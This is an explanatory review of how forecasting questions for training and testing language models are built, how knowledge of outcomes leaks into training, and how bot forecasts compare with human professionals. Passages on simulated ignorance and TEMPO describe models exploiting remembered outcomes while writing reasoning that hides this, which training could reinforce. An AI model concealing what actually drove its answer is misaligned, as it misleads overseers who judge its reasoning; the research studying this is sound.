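Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, combined questions from forecasting sites with questions that a program produces from databases by filling in a template. They built ForecastBench to test models, but they also publish its questions and outcomes, which others can use for training. This was its question bank at launch:

| Source | Questions | Largest topic | Typical question |
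|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 915 | Sport (51%) | Will four Starship launches reach space in 2024? |
| Metaculus | 722 | Science and technology (24%) | Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024? |
| Manifold | 405 | Miscellaneous (41%) | Will Ukraine regain control of Crimea by the end of 2024? |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 18 | Miscellaneous (32%) | – |
| ACLED (conflict data) | 3,220 | Security (100%) | Will a country have more protests than its recent average? |
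| Yahoo Finance | 509 | Economics (100%) | Will a share price be higher than on the forecast date? |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Health (50%) | Will a vaccine exist for a certain disease? |
| FRED (economic data) | 166 | Economics (100%) | Will an interest rate have risen? |
| DBnomics (public statistics) | 52 | Environment (100%) | Will a French weather station be warmer than on the forecast date? |
| All | 6,435 | Security (52%) | |

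*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), which tested models on 100 ForecastBench questions, includes the examples from forecasting sites. Paleka and colleagues list the templates.

Conflict statistics make up half of the question bank, but they do not dominate the tests, because Karger and colleagues draw equally from each source when they release 1,000 questions every two weeks. This creates another imbalance, since 52 nearly identical questions about French temperatures get about as much weight as 915 varied ones from Polymarket. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, criticizes the benchmark for including a topic of little practical relevance, the ratings of professional chess players.

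Template questions are convenient for calibration training because a program can read their outcomes from a table. But a model can do well on them by learning how often a price or a temperature rises over a week. Paleka and colleagues compare much of the benchmark to time-series prediction, which gives a model little practice in weighing conflicting news reports.

### From 248,321 articles to 52,183 questions

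Chandak and colleagues wanted more questions than people write, so they generated them from news articles. They illustrate each step with a question about who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. That question comes from a later article than any in their training set, OpenForesight, which ends in April 2025. The counts are for the training set.

| Step | Number left | The Ukraine question |
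|---|---|---|
| Collect news articles | 248,321 articles | *The Guardian* reports on 17 July that parliament has confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko |
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 questions | A model writes the question, some background, the resolution criteria and the answer |
| Check each question against its article | 295,274 | The article clearly settles the answer |
| Keep the best question per article | 157,260 | The question has one clear answer and wide relevance |
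| Remove wording that gives away the answer | 150,500 | The background mentions a scheduled vote but no candidate |
| Remove unsuitable answer types, such as numbers | 62,279 | The answer is a name |
| Remove questions that resolved before 2024 | 52,183 | The resolution date is in 2025 |

For the training set, DeepSeek v3 wrote the questions and Llama-4-Maverick checked and edited them. The check against the article rejected 60% of candidates, usually because the article did not settle the answer.

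Filtering by answer type removed more than half of the questions left after the earlier filters. About 45% of the answers in the finished data are people's names and another 20% are places. A model trained on them gets plenty of practice judging its confidence in names, but none with quantities such as an inflation rate. *Forbes* and the *Hindustan Times* supplied three-quarters of the source articles, partly because Reuters, the Associated Press and other major outlets block automated collection.

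Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B forecast better after training on 10,000 fully filtered questions than after training on 30,000 from which they had only removed giveaways. To check the answers, they gave Qwen3-32B each question with its source article, and it answered 95% correctly.

The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents per question. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert to resolve questions by hand with AI assistance, and each question took 13 minutes. At that pace, resolving a set the size of OpenForesight would take more than 11,000 hours.

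The dates are less reliable than the answers. News outlets sometimes report an event long after it happened, so the pipeline uses the publication date or an earlier date proposed by the model. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to look for the true date, and only 64% of questions passed. They skipped this step for the training data because of its cost. Some training questions are therefore probably about events that were already public, and on those, training rewards a model for high confidence in an answer it found in the news.

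### Why news favours events that happened

Yes-or-no questions written from news articles tend to resolve "yes", even when the event would have seemed very unlikely beforehand, because newspapers rarely report that something didn't happen. They report that schools have closed in one state, for example, but rarely mention that schools stayed open in another. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from an earlier dataset about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer was yes, but nobody would have thought to ask before the body was found.

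A proper scoring rule does not prevent this, because it rewards probabilities that match the training questions. If most of the oddly specific events in a dataset happened, the best-scoring model gives such events high probabilities. It will look well calibrated on other questions from the same generator but be badly overconfident about events in general. Some researchers add altered versions of each question that resolve the other way. Paleka and colleagues consider this an incomplete fix, because the questions are still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

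Open-ended questions avoid the excess of "yes" answers, but they still assume that something happened. The Ukraine question assumes that parliament will confirm somebody by 17 July. A careful forecaster in early July would have given some probability to a delay. Because the model that writes the questions copies every answer from an article, training rarely penalises a model for ignoring this possibility.

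### Writing the question before the event

The alternative is to write questions without access to the outcome. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues did this for past events by freezing a news archive at a chosen date and generating yes-or-no questions only from earlier articles. The questions had horizons of days to several weeks.

They discarded questions that the resolver could not settle with high confidence, which may bring back some of the bias towards events that happened. Bosse and colleagues explain that a "no" can be hard to establish. If there are no reports of a US attack on Greenland, it is safe to conclude that there was none, but a lack of search results about an addition to a sanctions list is only weak evidence that it did not happen. Among questions about obscure events, discarding the uncertain ones is therefore likely to remove more where the event did not happen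 than where it did.

Bosse and colleagues used language models to write questions before anyone knew the answers. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, they gave the models 2,500 short texts for inspiration, mostly news articles, along with forecasts of company revenue. The models searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions to resolve between 15 October and 31 December. Without the search, models proposed questions that were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when the launch had already been postponed to 2026.

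Other models then rated each question for quality, clarity and whether a program could resolve it. The team kept only questions with the top rating on all three, and had 1,499 left after removing duplicates. Human forecasters who reviewed a sample accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Of the 1,499 questions, 29.1% resolved "yes", almost the same share as on Metaculus. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, which were too high. The team built the set for evaluation, but training on questions like these could correct that bias. Training on yes-or-no questions drawn from reported events could make it worse.

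About a third of the questions in the set concern government and regulatory policy, and 121 concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Questions about one conflict often depend on the same few decisions, so a model learns less from these 121 outcomes than it would from 121 unrelated ones. Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution has announced a plan, questions about whether the plan will happen within three months almost always resolve "no". A model trained on many such questions could learn to give every announced plan a low probability, which would be right for a three-month deadline but probably too pessimistic for a three-year one.

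### Yes-or-no questions and open answers

Chandak and colleagues argue that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards, because a model has a good chance of being right for bad reasons. If the Ukraine question had been whether Svyrydenko would be confirmed by 17 July, a rollout that misread the news and assigned 90% would have outscored a careful one that assigned 60%, and the update would have favoured the worse reasoning. These errors average out only over many questions. In the open version, the model has to produce the right name, which it is much less likely to do by luck.

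Open-ended answers, however, need a grader that can recognise that "Geoffrey Hinton" and "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" are the same person. Chandak and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-4B as the grader during training and Llama-4-Scout for testing. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and the researchers' own checks found both to be at least 95% accurate. Grading errors affect calibration as well as accuracy. If a grader rejected 5% of correct answers, a model that was always right would score best by stating 95% confidence.

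Their finding that yes-or-no training barely helped on open-ended questions may partly reflect the age of the yes-or-no questions. They had to go back five years to find 20,000 suitable ones on Manifold. Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025 and, when asked, usually gives its training cutoff as October 2023 or June 2024, so its training text probably covered many of the outcomes. Where it did, the yes-or-no training rewarded the model for remembering outcomes. The open-ended questions came from recent *Forbes* articles, so the two sets differed in age and source as well as format.

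### Why long deadlines are rare

In offline training, a question must resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff and before the training run, which rules out most questions with distant deadlines. A few enter the data because the event happened early, so a distant deadline is a clue to the answer.

ForecastBench (Karger et al.) shows how slowly long-range outcomes arrive. It collects forecasts on each database question for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead, but the first published results covered only the four dates up to 180 days. For unresolved questions from forecasting sites, it scores models against the human crowd's latest forecast, which is available immediately but is not an outcome.

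Models trained on these datasets therefore learn mostly how confident to be about the next few weeks or months. Paleka and colleagues warn that success on short-term questions may not carry over to longer-term ones. A model could be well calibrated about whether a law will pass this quarter and still be overconfident about the next decade, and no current training set has enough long-term outcomes to correct that overconfidence.

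### Why every dataset expires

A question no longer tests forecasting once a newer model's training text includes the answer. This has happened to each large collection in turn. Autocast's test questions resolved by mid-2022. In 2023, *AutoCast++* avoided newer language models because they might have been trained on the answers, and in early 2024 Halawi and colleagues built a new dataset for the same reason. Their questions had resolved by January 2024, and by that autumn Karger and colleagues reported that the latest models had training cutoffs after that date.

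OpenForesight and the 1,499 questions from Bosse and colleagues are now also too old for the newest models. Claude Fable 5 has a January 2026 cutoff, so its training data may include the answer to any of them. For such a model, the recorded outcomes are no different from answers fixed by researchers. Researchers can still use the questions to compare training methods on older models such as Qwen3-8B, but they are of little use for improving a current model's forecasts.

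The period from which a developer can draw fresh questions is also getting shorter. Paleka and colleagues show that knowledge cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, while new models appear more often. For a model with GPT-6 Astra's cutoff of 30 April 2026, a training run in early December can use about seven months of outcomes, so its questions can't test forecasts any further ahead than that. If companies began to update their models' knowledge continuously, this period might disappear.

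Chandak and colleagues present their pipeline as more durable than the dataset because anyone can rerun it on newer articles. ForecastBench adds questions every night. Its ten-year questions from 2024 will remain unresolved longer than any others in these collections, but they cannot provide a reward until 2034.

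## How does knowledge of the outcome leak into training?

Offline training works only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model before it gives a probability. Researchers call such a leak temporal leakage. The outcome can leak through the model's weights, the articles it reads, the question itself, or the model's training on other questions.

### Why leaks teach overconfidence

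A proper scoring rule rewards a model for using every clue, including clues that did not exist on the forecast date. Suppose the evidence available in advance supports a 70% probability for each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. A forecaster who gives 70% every time has an average Brier score of 0.21. If each prompt also contains a hint about the outcome, a model that follows the hints can assign 95% to the events that happened and 5% to the others, which improves the average score to 0.0025.

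When training questions contain hints of the outcome, the update strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct forecasts, which may include jumping from moderate evidence to near-certainty. Real future questions contain no such hints. If the model still forecasts 95% when the evidence supports 70%, its average Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. A calibration check on the leaky questions would not catch this, because all of the model's 95% forecasts come true there, which makes it look slightly underconfident.

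Even a faint hint of the outcome can improve a forecast's score substantially. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes a leak as pulling a forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If the leak covers a fraction w of the distance, the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². For an event that happened, a forecast of 70% made without the leak scores 0.09. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 85%, lowers the score to 0.0225, three-quarters of the possible improvement. In a group of rollouts, one that picks up a weak hint therefore gets a clear advantage over one that relies on the evidence alone.

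### Memory in the model's weights

A model may have read about the event during its original training, and its stated knowledge cutoff is only a rough guide to whether it has. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an official cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November in San Francisco, although the meeting was not announced until 8 November. They caution that this is not proof, because the press was already discussing a visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

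Even an accurate cutoff may apply only to the main body of training text. Companies later train their models on which answers people prefer, and this data can mention more recent events. So can the standing instructions in an app. In 2025, the instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

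A stated cutoff can also be later than the newest relevant text in the training data. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the training text of the open model OLMo-2 for US Federal Reserve statements and minutes. The most recent were dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. This error causes no leak, but it can lead a developer to discard usable questions.

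Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date as the limit. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a collection of environments for training and testing forecasters on past events, uses the release date when a developer reports no cutoff. Its evaluation period begins on 1 March 2026, which is safe for GLM-5, released on 11 February. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *Forecast-Dojo* relies on a stated cutoff of 16 February, only 13 days before the evaluation period begins.

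A stricter remedy is to train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. This would also ease the shortage of fresh questions, because developers could train a model whose text ends in 2013 on more than a decade of recorded outcomes. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens, or word fragments. Each model's instruction-following examples also came from its own period, since ordinary instruction data could have reintroduced later facts.

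In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained date-limited models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens, and saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of the same size, and 58.5% for a Gemma model a quarter of the size. Despite the sizeable gap with Gemma-3-4B, they conclude that removing later text reduces performance very little. After instruction tuning, the date-limited model scored only 31% on a test of following simple instructions, such as length limits. Training on forecasts requires a model that can weigh several articles and state a probability in the right format, so models like this may still be too weak for it.

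Collections of old text can also contain modern words. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions an earlier model, built from London texts of 1800 to 1875, that produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". talkie-lm trained *talkie 13b* on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 and used old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias to teach it to follow instructions. It then used a language model to judge *talkie 13b*'s answers, which could have introduced some modern knowledge.

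Date-limited models are already useful for checking how much other models remember. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a quarter of strong growth than to a quarter of weak growth, which would be 50% for random guessing. Some models that could not have known most of the answers scored as high as 64% because their guesses happened to line up with periods of strong or weak growth, so a score above 50% is not evidence of memory. However, six of seven ordinary models beat a date-limited model that never had access to the outcomes, which suggests that they remembered which years had strong growth.

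### Articles found by search

A model with no memory of an event can still read about it if a search returns later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question, they collected around 100 pages that supposedly dated from before it opened. The language model gpt-oss-120b then graded how much each page revealed about the answer. Its grades matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample.

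| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't always catch such leaks. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal an outcome, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict runs to 2025 and includes no war, which shows that there was none by 2024.

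El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by giving gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that contained major clues. This probably overstates the effect in an ordinary search, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and showed the leaky pages without the clean ones. Leaks were more common for older questions. For questions from 2021, 46% of Google's pages contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

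Search rankings can leak information even when every page predates the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 favoured US politics. They consider this leakage likely but not certain, because nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2018. A filter that removes pages containing later facts cannot correct such a ranking, because these pages contain none.

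Some developers still prefer to filter the live web, which offers far more material than any archive. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts a language model between the forecaster and its web tools to block later content. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) shows that checking publication dates isn't enough. In 200 samples of training data, its date-limited search returned no pages dated after the limit, but Claude Opus 4.8 found later information in 23 of the samples.

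In the Polymarket experiment with ReMax, Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to look for leaked news and removed the affected questions, but they describe doing this only for the test set. Leaks in the training news could therefore have affected what the model learned, though a clean test set would make them less likely to inflate the reported score.

Chandak and colleagues instead used a frozen archive of monthly news snapshots, with a million articles from 60 sources, and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the resolution date. Even with this gap, the news raised accuracy by 9% to 18% across the models they tested. Freezing the archive prevents later edits, but search rankings can still be biased because Chandak and colleagues chose passages with a modern language model, which may have learned associations from later events. Paleka and colleagues suggest using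 an older model or a simple word-matching search, but either would probably find less relevant articles.

### Clues in the question

Paleka and colleagues illustrate what they call logical leakage with a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a researcher who collected resolved questions in 2025 would have included it with the answer "no". The answer "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knew the question had resolved by 2025 could therefore rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health.

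They found the same problem in at least 3.8% of the questions collected by Halawi and colleagues. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The collection ended in January 2024, and the question could have resolved by then only if a war had already begun. In another dataset, PROPHET, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for this reason. A model trained on many such questions could learn that an event with a distant deadline almost always happens, and then give far too high a probability to a new question with a 2036 deadline.

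The remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the researchers collected it. The question about the Queen failed this test in 2025 but would pass it now, because her hundredth birthday would have been in April 2026. Turtel and colleagues similarly limited their test set to questions originally scheduled to close before they built the dataset.

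Questions written after the event can also give away the answer through their wording. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer questions that another team had generated from news. They balanced the yes-or-no answers so that always choosing the same one would score 50%. DeBERTa received no articles and had no access to the outcomes, but it answered more than 80% of the generated yes-or-no questions correctly. On human-written questions, it scored 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold. Most of its success on the generated questions therefore probably came from patterns in their wording.

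Chandak and colleagues told the model that wrote OpenForesight's questions not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the questions that passed the earlier checks still contained the answer word for word. A second model removed about 90% of these cases by rewriting or rejecting the questions, and an exact text search caught the rest. Subtler hints may remain, because a text search cannot catch a description that points to the right person without naming them.

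They also tested how such leaks affect training. Using the same settings, they trained Qwen3-8B separately on 30,000 unfiltered questions and on 30,000 from which they had removed leaked answers. The unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting than before training, while the cleaned ones improved it. They suggest that the model learned to look for the answer in the question, which was useless on validation questions without such clues. They measured accuracy and the Brier score, so the test does not show how much of the damage was to calibration.

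### What other training questions reveal

Even a question that leaks nothing by itself can become leaky after the model trains on related ones. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on who will win an election and then on who will win the primaries. The reward on the first question can teach the model who won the election, and therefore who won that candidate's primary. Similarly, an answer about a company's bankruptcy could help with questions about its revenue, share price and chief executive.

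A single reward reveals little about the outcome of a yes-or-no event because it changes the weights only slightly, but the effect can add up over repeated passes or many questions about the same event. Turtel's and Chandak's teams disagree about whether this makes a single pass in date order necessary. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) expresses regret that training and validation questions were not separated by date, but reports that this made no practical difference in later experience. It does not report a measured size for the effect either.

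Paleka and colleagues conclude that training in date order prevents the model from using later events but teaches it to forecast only over short periods. Suppose a question from January is whether inflation will exceed 3% in December. If researchers sort questions by when they resolve, the model will have trained on outcomes up to November before it reaches this one. It may have learned how inflation developed during the year, so a forecast meant to cover eleven months becomes practice at forecasting one month ahead. If researchers sort by forecast date instead, the model will train on the December outcome before it reaches a February question about inflation in March.

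Ye and colleagues used each outcome to score forecasts from several dates. They prove that this doesn't change the best forecast for each date, as long as each forecast uses only information from before its date. The proof concerns averages over all possible questions, so a model could still memorise outcomes from a limited training set. Grouping questions about the same event and using only some of them would reduce this risk but leave fewer questions. If the model trains on live questions, it cannot have already seen the outcome it is asked to forecast.

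### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Developers could train a model on any past event if it could ignore everything it had learned after a given date. The simplest approach is to tell the model to ignore it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then compared questions that had resolved before all the models' cutoffs with questions that resolved after them.

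The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the rest. Zhang and Stadie caution that models also legitimately know more about some periods than others, which can look like leakage. But Li and colleagues found that scores worsened sharply at each model's cutoff. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered the period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, had 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

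Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining advantage in Brier score than the others (0.097 against 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written explanations contained no visible reference to later events. So a developer can't confirm that a training example is free of leaked knowledge by reading the model's reasoning. If the model uses a memory without mentioning it, training rewards an explanation that looks careful but did not produce the forecast.

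*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents TimeSPEC, a system that checks each claim in the model's reasoning. The model first searches for older material and drafts a forecast. A checker then splits the explanation into claims and looks up when each became public. If any came too late, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which also goes through the checker. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

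They tested it on 1,942 questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs. To measure leakage, they weighted each claim by how much it changed the forecast and calculated the share of this weight that came from later information. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B:

| Method | Leaked share of reasoning | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Instruction plus self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
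| Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

TimeSPEC kept most of the benefit of searching and removed most of the visible leakage. It also cut the leaked share from 17–19% with ordinary search to 3–4% on 827 questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where leaked facts could come only from the search. But the model that makes the final forecast may still have learned the outcome in training, and the checker can examine only what the model writes down. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method blocks leaked knowledge without removing it.

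A stock-market test of TimeSPEC suggests that some memory of the outcome may remain. The model had to rank companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, using only information from before the pandemic. On a scale where random rankings average 0.5, it scored 0.704 with only an instruction to respect the date and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. The paper interprets the second score as what an honest analyst could have achieved. In a later paper, the same model scored 0.497 on stock questions from after its training cutoff. The comparison is imperfect because the market periods differ, but memory of the pandemic could explain some of the difference.

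The later paper, *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), uses reinforcement learning to train models to respect the date limit. The model must list its evidence with dates, and a checker counts the claims that are too recent. If any rollout in a group contains such a leaked claim, each rollout's reward depends only on its own number of leaked claims: 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The model earns a reward for accuracy only when no rollout in the group contains a leaked claim. Zhang and Stadie separated the two goals because differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty for leaks in a combined reward.

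Across three tasks and two Qwen models, training with TEMPO reduced the share of leaked claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. TimeSPEC leaked less in five of the six comparisons, but it has to search and check every new forecast, while the trained model answers in a single pass.

However, TEMPO's training questions cover events that the models may remember, and its accuracy reward lets a model score well by choosing old evidence that happens to support the remembered answer. The checker would accept this evidence because its dates are valid. Training could then teach the model to hide its memory better, which would fit the pattern Li and colleagues found in reasoning models.

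Zhang and Stadie argue that the trained models are making real predictions, because they do better than untrained models do on events after their cutoffs. But the two sets of events differ, and hidden memory would produce the same advantage. Like standard GRPO, TEMPO divides by the standard deviation, which can push forecasts to extremes under a Brier reward. Its court-case task uses a reward based on the Brier score, but the paper reports no calibration error for that task.

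## What does scoring a model's past forecasts show?

A researcher can record a model's probabilities while the questions are open and score them once they resolve, or run a backtest on events that have already resolved. The same scoring formulas apply to both, but the outcome can leak to the model only in a backtest.

### How ForecastBench and FutureEval work

The two best-known tests of stored forecasts are ForecastBench and FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus.

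ForecastBench uses "market questions", which come from forecasting sites, and "dataset questions", which are made from templates. Teams may enter any system, including one that searches the web or combines several models. A system gets a preliminary rank once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and joins the main leaderboard after 50 days. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The organisers last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so they estimate statistically how the group would have done on today's questions.

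In FutureEval, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. During the Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later, and the bots submitted their forecasts automatically. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and worked in private, so the bots could not copy them. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that scored best on the other questions.

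The comparison uses a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or about −15. The score is the bots' log score minus the professionals', multiplied by 100. The bots cannot change the professionals' part, so they still get the best expected score by reporting their true probability estimates.

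### Have the bots caught up?

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots finished the latest season 0.26 points per question behind the professionals. The last column of this table converts each season's average score into a single forecast. If the professionals had given a 70% probability to an event that happened, the bots would have got that score by giving it the probability shown.

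| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Equivalent to saying |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither season of 2026. The summer gap was 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. This does not prove they are equal, because the implied standard error is about 3 points, so a true lead of around 6 points for either side would still fit the data.

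The near-tie also applies only to a selected group of bots. A team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, compared with nine in the spring.

ForecastBench produced a similar result in July 2026, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute could not statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and it plans to poll superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

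Besides the old human baseline, another reason for doubt is that models may copy human forecasts. Paleka and colleagues note that prediction-market questions often have public forecasts, which a model can find in its training text or through a search. For example, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that copies the market price will match the crowd without forecasting anything. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection to the parity claim, citing a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and market prices. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is right that a leaderboard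 cannot show where a probability came from.

Copying matters even more for calibration than for accuracy. Market prices are usually well calibrated, so a model that repeats them will be too. But its calibration on those questions doesn't show how confident it should be on a question that has no market.

### What do these scores show about calibration?

Two forecasters can have the same average score but differ in calibration. Suppose two teams forecast a set of questions, half of which resolve "yes", so the uncertainty part of the Brier score is 0.25. One team is perfectly calibrated and has a discrimination of 0.07. The other has a calibration error of 0.02 and a discrimination of 0.09. Both get a Brier score of 0.18. The head-to-head score in FutureEval and the overall accuracy scores in ForecastBench combine calibration and discrimination in the same way, so a model could match experts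 on these scores despite being overconfident, if its better discrimination makes up for it.

Prophet Arena, another test that uses stored forecasts, does report calibration separately. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives results for 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The models' Brier scores all fell between 0.18 and 0.22, but their calibration varied much more. Strong models generally had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 or less, while weaker models had an ECE of 0.06 to 0.2. The leading commercial models had about the same Brier scores as the market and were better calibrated.

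An ECE of 0.2 adds at least 0.04 to the Brier score, because the average of the squared gaps is never smaller than the square of the average gap. All the models' scores fell within a range 0.04 wide, so a weak model with an ECE near 0.2 could close much of its distance from the best models by correcting its probabilities. For a model with an ECE of 0.05, calibration may account for as little as 0.0025 of the score, and further progress has to come mostly from discrimination.

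Comparing Brier scores across topics or seasons can also mislead. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a backtest on Polymarket questions, warns that Brier scores can differ between categories even when calibration does not. A forecaster who always gives a topic's overall rate of "yes" outcomes is perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.09 on a topic where that rate is 10% and 0.25 on one where it is 50%. FutureEval avoids this problem by comparing the bots with people on the same questions.

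A well-calibrated bot may also contain a badly calibrated model. According to *FutureEval*, Metaculus' overview of the series, most winning bot makers combine several forecasts, adjust the result with a calibration formula and cap it at a minimum and a maximum. These steps can remove overconfidence without changing the model's weights, so a developer can learn little from the tournament about whether the model's own stated confidence is well calibrated. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, has the impression that AI agents are now close to the best humans but still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. De Neufville also likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

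### Why stored forecasts are poor training data

A model is often obsolete by the time its stored forecasts can be scored. The Spring 2026 season of FutureEval closed in mid-April, and its last questions resolved in May. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), which analyzes that season, appeared on 2 September. Most of the leading bot makers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.4, and Anthropic had since released Claude Fable 5. Bot makers could also switch models during the season, so a bot's score may not measure any single model.

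A record of an old model's forecasts could in principle help to train a new model, but it doesn't show what the new model would have forecast. Suppose the old model gave 90% to a set of events and 70% of them happened. A developer might then lower the new model's 90% forecasts to 70%. If those forecasts were already well calibrated, the change would make them underconfident and worsen their average Brier score by 0.2², or 0.04.

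Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it rewards the rollouts of the model in training, not the old model's 90% forecast. A developer could train the new model to imitate the old one's best forecasts, but the new model would then learn from the old model's reasoning instead of having its own corrected.

A developer can still use the old questions, their outcomes and, if someone saved them, the articles the old model read for offline training. Those articles cannot contain information from after the forecast. But one FutureEval season supplies only about 300 questions, and the runs described earlier mostly used thousands.

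### Why a backtest cannot reveal its own leaks

Researchers usually check a backtest for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. If the model does better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembers some of the outcomes.

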